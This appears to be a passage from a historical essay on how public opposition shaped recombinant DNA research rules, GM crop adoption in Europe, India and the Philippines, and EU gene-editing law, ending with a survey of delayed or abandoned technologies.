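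The council turned the verdict into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci had tried to ban the research completely, but voted for the ordinance after his amendment failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to use weakened EK2 bacteria for all P3 work, test their new organisms for drug resistance, and try to detect whether any had survived in workers' intestines. Breaking the rules could cost $200 a day and lead the city to close the laboratory. The ordinance also barred experiments that NIH rated above P3 with EK2, which kept most shotgun work on human DNA out of the city. If NIH lowered its requirements for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

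Outsiders with no stake in the research studied the evidence for four months and arrived at almost the same rules as the scientists. The main result of the moratorium was the ordinance. It probably delayed little research, since it covered only the riskier experiments and Harvard was still planning its laboratory when the moratorium began.

### Congress and the courts

Cambridge was soon one of several places with its own rules. Princeton in New Jersey, Berkeley in California and three other towns made the NIH guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland. Fredrickson feared a patchwork of conflicting local laws, while others worried that companies could do as they liked. Both concerns were reasons for a national law, and members of Congress proposed 16 bills in 1977, by Talbot's count.

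None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Supporters of a law disagreed over whether it should stop towns from setting stricter standards, and scientists, alarmed by the heavy penalties in some drafts, lobbied hard against them. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the moratorium, now wanted less public attention. In 1977 he wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", Distillations reports. Berg and the other scientists who called for the pause in 1974 had started a movement that wanted more regulation than they did, and they spent the next few years restraining it.

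Opponents also went to court. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued to block a federal experiment designed to measure the risk. The suits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and was also the basis for the Calvert Cliffs ruling on nuclear plants. NIH had issued its guidelines before completing such a study. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that he could not wait because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists". NIH finished the study in October 1977, and in March 1978 a judge let the risk experiment proceed.

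The same law worked better for Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered bacteria that live on leaves so that they no longer carried a protein on which frost forms. The researchers wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect them from frost. The NIH director had been able to make exceptions to the ban on outdoor release since 1978, and he approved this one in June 1983. Rifkin and others sued that September.

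In May 1984, a week before the experiment was due to start, a district court stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, upheld the order stopping the experiment because NIH had not studied the environmental effects properly, but lifted the ban on approving other releases.

Rifkin's foundation won little after that. In June 1985 a court refused to stop NIH from reviewing releases by private firms. By then the Environmental Protection Agency was taking over such decisions. It licensed a company to test similar bacteria, and a judge upheld the permit, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The bacteria went onto Californian strawberries and potatoes in April 1987, almost three years after the scheduled date of the test Rifkin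 had blocked. No company ever brought them to market, though it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

Counting every approved experiment that did not happen as a success for the movement would overstate its effect. By 1985 there were three such experiments, and opponents had stopped only one. The other two were earlier releases that NIH had approved, of modified maize at Stanford University and of tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell University. Both were prevented by technical reasons, not by opposition.

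### What loosened and what stayed

Within six months of the guidelines' publication, Fredrickson thought they needed revising. Molecular biologists had written them with little help from specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts concluded that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

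The rules nonetheless stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, because NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. Each proposed change went through hearings and legal review, and critics who had lost the argument over safety could still object to how NIH was making the decision. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They lowered the required barriers for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. They also included a procedure for further changes, and NIH then amended them about every three months, nearly always to relax them. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

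As the barriers came down, more outsiders gained a say. Cambridge had asked in 1977 for at least one community member on each institution's committee, and NIH's 1978 revision required two everywhere. NIH's own committee grew from 14 scientists to 25 members, at least six of whom had knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Nobody has shown that NIH copied Cambridge, and the health secretary's staff and environmental groups were also pressing for similar changes. But the scientists had not wanted this. Fredrickson says they at first rejected nearly every suggestion of local control because they did not want local committees to second-guess their experiments.

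These arrangements outlasted the fear that produced them. In 2014 the guidelines still bound every institution that received NIH money for such research, according to Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014), and laboratories still sort their work into four levels of containment, called biosafety levels. The strict barriers of 1976 therefore count as a delay, but the committees and the practice of grading experiments by risk made a lasting change to how the technology is used.

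### Did research slow down or move?

The most specific estimate of the delay comes from LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's committee. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he writes that Asilomar and the committee set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gives no calculation, and as a defender of the process he had some reason to prefer a low figure. Fredrickson is harsher in his preface, where he says that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and even made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

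Results from the time support Walters. Researchers got bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, both while the strict rules applied. But the delay fell unevenly. Someone working with harmless bacteria at P1 hardly noticed the rules, whereas Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England for a few weeks in 1978. That attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. The group that succeeded first, working with the new company Genentech, had built the gene from chemicals. The rules favoured this method because it needed no human DNA.

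Comparing countries cannot show what would have happened without the moratorium, because every major scientific country had rules. Industrial countries adopted them at about the same time and relaxed them roughly in parallel. Britain's version prohibited no experiments outright, although its lower levels of physical containment were somewhat stricter.

Cambridge became the centre of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies despite its strict rules. Scheffler argues that the rules helped. Companies there knew what they could build, and so did their lenders and landlords, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). When nearby Somerville debated its own ordinance in 1981, Mark Ptashne, who had spoken for Harvard at the Cambridge hearings, said that his company would follow any rules the city set. The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* reports that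 the company needed only P1 and P2 laboratories anyway. A year later Vellucci came to the opening of Biogen's laboratory in Cambridge and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

This is good evidence that the ordinance did not keep the industry out, but weaker evidence that it attracted companies. Harvard and MIT were already in Cambridge, and companies their professors founded wanted to be nearby. Firms that looked at the ordinance and went elsewhere would have left few traces in the city's archives.

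The same problem affects most of what historians know about the moratorium. NIH published its hearings, letters and other documents in seven volumes, the first four of which run to 4,015 pages, and Fredrickson could draw on his diaries. Historians can establish from these papers who decided what and when. The papers also preserve opinions that people later softened, such as Berg's complaint to the senator. They are less reliable on whether everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed", and no known document contradicts this. But nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had good reason not to record it.

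Some participants were also hiding things from the others. A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the gene-joining method of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed his letter. Cobb thinks the effort would have looked self-serving if the application had become public. Waiting could set back the two men's research, but their universities also stood to profit if the public trusted the technique. The archives contain no evidence that the patent influenced their decision to sign, though memoirs could hardly rule it out.

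### Responsible restraint or a narrowed question

Admirers of Asilomar praise biologists for stopping work before anyone was hurt, because they could not rule out harm. Walters points out that biologists in 1974 had no firm basis for estimating the danger, so caution was reasonable even though the danger proved small. He also thinks their openness helped the public trust scientists later. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's legacy more in this example of scientists governing themselves than in its particular rules.

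The critics' main complaint is that the scientists chose which question to ask. Activists from the group Science for the People stayed away from Asilomar and sent an open letter demanding that the public have a say. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, compares American and British policy and treats the end of the dispute over hazards as a political event as well as a scientific one. In her reading, the experts at Falmouth and similar meetings dealt mainly with whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and left aside other organisms, the safety of workers in future factories, and deliberate misuse. Krimsky, after his time on the Cambridge board, also criticised scientists for keeping control of the issue, and he surveyed their ties to companies for Science for the People's *Decoding Biotechnology* (1985). *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, extends the objection to human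 gene editing, where the Asilomar model would again confine debate to "the risks that scientists know best".

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the organiser of a reunion in 2000 reports that the veterans themselves believed the original meeting had succeeded only because its planners had limited it to safety.

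The complaint about control is weaker for laboratory safety than for the subjects that nobody put to a vote. Seven Cambridge residents had the power to recommend a ban and came out close to NIH's position, which suggests that a wider group at Asilomar would have written similar rules. Biological weapons were not on the agenda in 1975, supposedly because a treaty had just dealt with them. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, but a debate there would hardly have stopped the programme. The complaint applies better to patents, because American universities and agencies could have set different terms for them while the industry was still tiny.

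The 50th anniversary meeting was something like the one the critics had wanted. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous peoples. They discussed weapons, ownership, the release of modified organisms and "mirror life" (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules). Even so, GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, objected that reporters had to register with the organisers.

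The participants in the 2025 meeting did not reach a common position. They published 27 separate "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of those present. They did not debate editing human embryos, and they hardly discussed the most disputed experiments on viruses. Cobb, who was one of them, notes that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle. There was also a moratorium to end in 1975, whereas in 2025 nobody had stopped work or was waiting for an answer.

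## Tracing the chain of events: genetically modified crops

Most laboratory rules for recombinant DNA had been relaxed by 1982, but crops made with the same technique later met far more resistance in Europe. According to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018), farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 185.1 million in 2016. The United States had about 72 million hectares in 2016, or 39 per cent of the total, while the whole EU had about 136,000, nearly all of it Spanish maize.

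Campaigners fought the crops on both sides of the Atlantic, so the existence of a movement does not explain the gap. In process tracing, a researcher looks for the explanation within a single case by splitting a large outcome, such as the absence of GM maize from German fields, into the decisions that led to it. The researcher asks who made each decision, when and why, and looks for evidence that would be different if something other than protest had caused the decision.

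### Four tests for a cause

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts such evidence into four tests, according to how much passing the test strengthens an explanation and how much failing it weakens the explanation.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out |
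| Smoking gun | Strongly supported | Only a little weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

Many of the hoop tests rely on dates, because a protest cannot have caused a decision that came before it. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, and 27 others cut down GM maize in a Norfolk field, in what became Britain's most famous crop destruction. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Before the raid, every large British supermarket chain had turned against GM ingredients, and European ministers had announced that they would block new approvals, so the raid caused neither decision.

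Earlier attacks pass the same test without proving much. The French government supported GM crops in 1997. In January 1998, José Bové and other French farmers spoiled GM maize seed at a Nérac storage facility owned by the Swiss company Novartis, and their trial brought the subject to a large audience. By 1999 the government was pressing for an EU-wide suspension. The publicity is only weak evidence that the attack helped change the government's position.

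### From the docks to the supermarket

In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. A few weeks later the EU approved imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive the company's weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace protested at the ports. American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and much processed food contains soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid the GM beans.

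At about this time, British campaigners began talking of "genetic pollution" and "Frankenfoods", casting Monsanto as the villain and pressing shops to stop selling GM food, according to *Reading Summaries (9): Anti-Genetic Engineering Movement in the U.S. and Britain* (2017). Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 53 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

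Mad cow disease alone probably does not explain this rise. In 1996 two British chains sold a purée that the British firm Zeneca made from GM tomatoes, in prominently labelled cans. It was about 18 per cent cheaper by weight than the ordinary purée beside it, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Mohorčich notes that it outsold every competitor through that summer, just after the ministers' admission. In Austria, 69 per cent of people opposed GM food in 1996, five years before the country found its first infected cow. The movement also began before the scare. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces its origins to the United States about thirty years earlier. The disease probably made people trust campaigners more and officials less, without determining their views on soya.

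Iceland, a frozen-food chain, was the first to act. In March 1998 it promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-label food by 1 May. Officials told the company that it would not find non-GM crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999). Years later its founder, Malcolm Walker, wrote that the move was "very much my personal decision", in an article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch as *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*. His account weakens the case that protest caused the change, but his reason, that companies were forcing the food on consumers, was also a common complaint among campaigners.

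Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed in March 1999, one day apart. Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reports that they joined a group of retailers, including Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, to find GM-free supplies. Tesco, the largest British chain, and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, gave way on 27 April.

The evidence on Tesco is the best for any single retailer. Waugh (1999), in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*, reports that environmentalists had been criticising Tesco as the only big chain that refused to respond to public concern. Tesco announced its change of policy a few hours after a cabinet minister, Jack Cunningham, defended GM food in Parliament, so government pressure is an implausible cause. It also agreed to work with Greenpeace to find new suppliers, which a company would be unlikely to do if it had changed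 its policy for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

The change cost Tesco little, because GM soya or maize was in just over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products. The company justified its decision with a survey in which one in four shoppers wanted GM products off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999). Hardly anyone would miss the GM products, because they were no tastier or healthier. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that a rather small percentage of its customers had demanded its ban, but that even fewer wanted GM food. Like the Wiltshire farmers who put their threshing machines out for the mob, the supermarkets had little reason to defend what they gave up.

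*Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce* (Houchin, 1999) reported that by December 1999 own-label products with GM ingredients were hard to find in British shops. Removing GM crops from animal feed was harder. Several chains promised meat or eggs from animals that had eaten no GM crops, but the largest British ones dropped such promises for poultry in 2013, saying that they could no longer get enough non-GM feed. Europe still imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, most of it GM, and feeds nearly all of it to animals. The campaign therefore removed GM ingredients from own-label products, but GM crops still enter the food supply through animal feed.

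### How the approvals stopped

The supermarkets did not cause the stop on approvals, because it began too early.

| Date | Governments | Shops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Austria and Luxembourg ban an EU-approved maize | |
| March 1998 | | Iceland promises to drop GM ingredients |
| April 1998 | Last EU approvals of GM crops | |
| March–April 1999 | | Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Unilever follow |
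| June 1999 | Five governments declare that they will block approvals | |
| May 2004 | Approvals resume | |

Only Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, had withdrawn GM ingredients before the last approvals, and it can hardly have led officials in Athens and Copenhagen to stop approving GM crops. The larger withdrawals that followed may have helped to prolong the halt.

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one government, which sent the file to the others. Any of them could object or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth knew that Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were wary, so they gave those countries' regulators scientific papers and put them in touch with critical scientists. One activist told Schurman and Munro, whose interviews Mohorčich quotes, that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy, so it was easy to critique them". By 1998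 the requests for more data had halted the system.

In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would prevent new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The 15 member states had 87 votes between them, weighted by size, and an approval needed 62, so 26 votes could block it. The five governments had 30 votes, with 10 each for France and Italy, 5 for Greece, 3 for Denmark and 2 for Luxembourg.

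But they could not have kept this up alone. When the governments failed to reach a decision, it went back by law to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which had used that power to approve an insect-resistant maize in January 1997. In 1999 the Commission still insisted that it had a "clear legal obligation" to process applications, as BioWorld reported, but it did not overrule the governments again until 2004. According to the summary on InforMEA, the WTO panel later attributed the stop to the five governments, the Commission or both.

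The movement also had allies in government. The French and German environment ministers, Dominique Voynet and Jürgen Trittin, both came from Green parties. Germany did not join the five but signed a softer statement with five other governments, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*. Trittin told reporters that the result would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", as quoted in Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). Elite conflict also went together with large cuts in nuclear programmes. Here it worked through governments that already sympathised with the campaigners and controlled a veto point.

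The most direct evidence that public opposition influenced the five governments is the reason they gave. Besides better risk assessment, their declaration refers to "the need to restore public and market confidence" (eu.dk, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, 1999). Politicians who acted only on new scientific findings would not have needed to mention confidence. The findings also came too late or were too weak to explain the halt in approvals. A study suggesting that GM maize pollen could harm monarch butterflies appeared in May 1999, a year after the last approval. The EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's ban, according to Mann (1999).

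Protectionism, the explanation that the American, Canadian and Argentine governments preferred, is harder to dismiss. The halt in approvals kept out some imported maize. But it also held up applications from European companies, and the Austrian ban covered a maize from Novartis as well as one from Monsanto. Britain, which had a large biotechnology industry, argued against the French plan for a suspension. This evidence casts doubt on the idea that the aim was to protect European seed companies.

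The five governments got their rules in 2003. Since April 2004, food made from GM crops has needed a label even if it contains no detectable altered DNA, as with refined oil. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient are exempt, and so are meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Firms must keep records for five years of where GM products came from and where they went. The Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004, a month after the rules took effect. The timing suggests the governments had meant what they said about labelling, or at least that they could no longer use it as a reason to block approvals.

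### Few supermarkets, many supermarkets

*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) attributes the British movement's success in effectively closing the market for GM food, and the negligible impact of a similar American movement, mainly to differences in the supply chain. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers, who sell to food manufacturers, who sell to supermarkets. Each seller depends on the next buyer, so a refusal near the consumer passes back up the chain until farmers stop planting the seed.

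British supermarkets could start such a refusal because they were few, and they had reason to because they competed hard on the quality of their own-label food. The four largest chains had over 70 per cent of grocery sales in Britain, so persuading them was enough to reach most shoppers. The four largest in the United States had 27 per cent. American handlers and manufacturers were more concentrated than the shops, but they had less contact with consumers. American supermarkets also tended to side with the biotechnology industry.

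In 1999, 27 per cent of Americans polled said they would be less likely to buy food from crops modified to resist insects, close to the one in four customers Tesco had cited that April. The two publics were not alike, since the questions differed and 51 per cent of the Americans said insect resistance would make them more likely to buy. Still, opposition from about a quarter of customers was enough to make Tesco act, while in the United States similar opposition led only a few manufacturers to act, including Heinz and the baby-food company Gerber.

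The comparison covers only two countries, so it has the same weakness as Kitschelt's study of nuclear power. American regulators judged each new food mostly by its own properties, whereas an EU law of 1990 required a separate, stricter procedure for anything made by genetic engineering. Americans also trusted their food regulators more than Europeans trusted theirs. American farmers had adopted the seed quickly, so by 1999 a ban would have hurt a large group of voters, while almost no European farmer had anything to lose. Any of these differences could explain the result without the supermarkets.

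### The American potato and wheat

A better test is to compare crops within the United States, where the regulators, the public and the seed company are the same. If Schurman and Munro are right, the campaign should have done best against crops that depended on a few buyers close to consumers.

In 1995 Monsanto introduced the NewLeaf, a potato genetically modified to produce a toxin against the Colorado beetle. A few companies, chiefly McDonald's, bought a large share of the American potato crop to make fries. Around 1999 and 2000, these companies and their suppliers told farmers that they did not want campaigns about GM fries. Processors stopped accepting the potato and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001, although regulators had approved it and no law had changed. The buyers had good reason to worry about campaigns and little reason to keep using the potato, since it saved money for farmers rather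 than restaurants.

Falling sales might have ended the NewLeaf potato anyway. A new insecticide that killed the same beetle had come on the market at about the same time, so the NewLeaf never covered more than a few per cent of American potato land. GM potatoes also returned after the withdrawal. Since 2015 the American company Simplot has sold one that bruises less, but McDonald's said it would not buy it.

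In May 2004 Monsanto shelved a wheat genetically modified to tolerate its weedkiller, mainly because of opposition from buyers abroad. The United States exports about half its wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe had warned that they would not accept a GM variety. Nobody could guarantee that GM and conventional grain would be kept separate, so even farmers who did not plant the new wheat might have lost customers. The Canadian Wheat Board, then the only exporter of wheat from western Canada, opposed the GM wheat for the same reason. European campaigns had thus changed what farmers in North Dakota could plant, without action by an American regulator.

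Monsanto also had commercial reasons to shelve its GM wheat, because farmers were planting less of the spring wheat it had designed the trait for. The result may turn out to be a long delay rather than a permanent end to GM wheat. Argentine farmers now grow a drought-tolerant GM wheat, and American regulators cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024.

GM soya and maize, by contrast, were widely adopted. By 2006, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American soya and 60 per cent of maize. Most of the American harvest becomes animal feed, oil, starch or syrup, so it passes through several companies before reaching consumers and often does not appear on the label as soya or maize. This pattern across crops is stronger evidence for the argument about buyers than the British comparison, but it suggests that closeness to the consumer mattered at least as much as the number of firms.

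### Why European fields stayed nearly empty

The return of approvals in 2004 made little difference to European farmland.

| Year | World, million hectares | EU, hectares (approximate) | EU share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 27.8 | 22,000 | 0.08% |
| 2007 | 114.3 | 110,000 | 0.10% |
| 2016 | 185.1 | 136,000 | 0.07% |
| 2023 | 206 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

In September 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It found "undue delays" in 24 of 27 pending applications and also ruled against the national bans, according to USTR. But it did not consider whether GM products were safe, and it could not order anyone to plant them. Member states repeatedly voted down the Commission's attempts to lift the bans. France, where farmers had planted about 20,000 hectares of GM maize in 2007, banned it in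 2008, and Germany did so in 2009.

The approvals that resumed were almost all for imports. Planting requires a separate approval, and the only crop that still has one is a maize approved in 1998 that resists the corn borer, a caterpillar. In 2010 the Commission approved a potato that the German company BASF had designed to make industrial starch. Farmers planted very little of it. In 2012 BASF stopped selling it in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. An EU court annulled the approval in 2013, and that year Monsanto dropped most of its remaining European planting applications.

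In 2015 a new EU law made the refusals legal by letting governments ban the planting of an approved crop for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use, farm policy or the effect on neighbouring farms. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, used it within the year. The compromise was meant to let the other countries go ahead with planting, but they hardly did. Governments that had opted out still voted against new planting approvals elsewhere, and few companies wanted to pay for an application that would open only a handful of markets.

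Weak demand also limited planting. Farmers who grew GM maize had to label it, sold it mostly as feed, and had to keep it apart from their neighbours' crops. Many farms also had little use for the available seed, which protected against corn borers, because these insects do serious damage only in warmer areas such as the Ebro valley in Spain.

Europe would therefore have grown fewer GM crops than America even without a movement. EU farmers grow about 9 million hectares of maize for grain, 6 million of rapeseed and 1.5 million of sugar beet, and GM seed exists for all three. Spanish farmers, who have been free to plant GM maize since 1998, have used it on up to about a third of their maize land, while American farmers use GM seed on about 90 per cent of theirs. Applying those shares to all three crops gives a rough estimate of 5 to 15 million hectares of GM crops in the EU without a movement.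 The actual area has never come near even the lower figure, so unless both estimates are badly wrong, low demand from farmers explains only part of the gap.

This is the clearest case so far of a lasting reduction in scale. Cultivation also partly moved elsewhere, since much of the GM soya and maize that European livestock eat grows in Brazil, Argentina and the United States.

### Aubergines in India, rice in the Philippines

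According to UNCTAD, the American government told the WTO panel that Europe's halt on GM approvals had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. This was plausible because a country that exports food to Europe could lose customers if buyers suspected that a shipment contained GM grain. The explanation does not fit the aubergine and Golden Rice disputes well, because farmers grow both crops mainly for people at home, and domestic campaigns and institutions decided the outcomes.

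India's regulators cleared an insect-resistant aubergine for planting in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities, where farmers, scientists and activists argued over the crop. In February 2010 he imposed a moratorium with no end date, which still stands. His published reasons included opposition from state governments, disagreement among scientists, the lack of independent tests and negative public feeling. These reasons are unusually direct evidence that protest affected a decision.

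Bangladesh, which has a similar climate to India's and the same insect, approved the aubergine in 2013. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues ran a trial there that gave the seed to randomly chosen villages. They reported in 2021 that yields were about 51 per cent higher and that farmers spent much less on pesticides, which gives a fairly good idea of what Indian farmers went without. India meanwhile let GM cotton spread to more than 90 per cent of its cotton land. Many farmers had planted it illegally before the government approved it in 2002, and it was not a food, so campaigners had neither growers nor worried consumers on their side.

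Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for planting. The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court, which in 2023 agreed to hear the environmental claim but did not stop the planting. It sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which in April 2024 revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant aubergine. The judges found no scientific consensus on safety and ordered a halt until the government could show it had met the legal requirements. As in the American lawsuits over nuclear plants and frost bacteria, opponents who could not persuade the regulator won by challenging its procedure.

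### What the delay cost

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life by going about a decade without Golden Rice. They also inferred that if governments held the rice back despite its benefits, those governments must have seen its risks as costing at least $199 million a year, and took this figure as a measure of the opponents' influence.

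The calculation is valid only if farmers could have planted the rice by the early 2000s, but no suitable variety existed then. The version announced in 2000 contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and an improved version appeared only in 2005. Later, the first line that breeders chose for the Philippines yielded less than ordinary rice, and they had to start again with another. The anthropologists Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argue that these problems, not activists, caused most of the delay before 2017. They also note that vitamin A deficiency among Philippine children fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without the rice.

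In *Golden Rice* (2019), Ed Regis, who supports the crop, blames its delay mostly on regulation, because even small field trials needed long reviews. Campaigners may have helped shape those rules, as they did the rules for American reactors. But the only long delay directly traceable to them came from the 2024 court ruling, and the harm it did depends on how many farmers would have grown the rice and how many children would have eaten it.

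European losses were small by comparison. Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that farmers in the EU could earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they grew GM crops wherever it was profitable. That is less than 2 per cent of what the EU spends on farm subsidies, which helps explain why European farmers never fought for GM seed. The estimate leaves out research that companies moved elsewhere and any crops they would have developed for Europe, so the real loss may be larger. But it also leaves out the premium some farmers earn for GM-free food.

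### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GMO law, so rules that campaigners had helped to win against earlier genetically modified crops also applied to the newer technology. The Commission proposed loosening the rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and member states adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU GMO rules in three decades.

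The EU's new rules for genomic techniques create two categories of plants, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once regulators have verified this, breeders can sell them like any other plant, with a label on the seed but not on the food. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label, and governments can ban their cultivation, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

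The older restrictions remain almost unchanged. Plants with genes from unrelated species, including the GM soya and maize of the 1990s, still fall under the old law. Gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1 either, as Shaw notes in *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow worldwide have these traits. Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

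Governments' positions have changed more than the law has. According to the Council of the EU's record, six countries, including Austria and Hungary, voted against the regulation, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained. None of the five governments that announced the blockade in 1999 was among these nine. The regulation's supporters had argued that the plants would need less pesticide and cope better with drought, a clearer benefit than the soya of 1996 had offered European shoppers or farmers.

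The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then gene-edited plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to overturn it, and a German organic plant-breeding association and others have brought a separate case, as GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. In Britain, opponents of a similar reform won in June 2026, when the High Court found that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping compulsory labels for gene-edited food, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*.

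Supermarkets' response this time may depend on labelling. Shoppers in 1999 could ask for GM-free food because retailers could test for foreign DNA and trace soya back to the farm. Tests may not be able to distinguish a category 1 plant from a conventionally bred one. A public database will list these plants, so a chain that wants to refuse them can still ask its suppliers which seed they used. However, it will have to keep records of the seed used even though no law will require them.

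## Comparing technologies: supersonic aircraft, aerosol sprays, face recognition and others

Machine-breaking, nuclear power, recombinant DNA and GM crops became famous because people fought over them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often opposition changes deployment. Campaigns that fade out in one town leave historians little to write about. Suppose 100 technologies meet organised opposition, and the opposition changes how people use 10 of them. If historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the other 90, successes make up 40 per cent of the published cases, four times the true rate.

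A movement that stops a technology early enough may also get no credit for it. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons states built but forget those they considered and dropped. People who come across an unbuilt technology tend to assume it would never have worked.

### Three longer lists

Maas began collecting cases of promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, for whatever reason, to find out whether advanced AI could be held back. Maas had counted about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study.

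Protest plays a small part in the essay's examples, and Maas attributes only a few of them to public pressure or real worry about risk. Cost and fear of accidents ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet committee stopped an early national computer network. In England, inventors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some of the causes are disputable. Maas writes that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but one reader replied that batteries may have been too weak.

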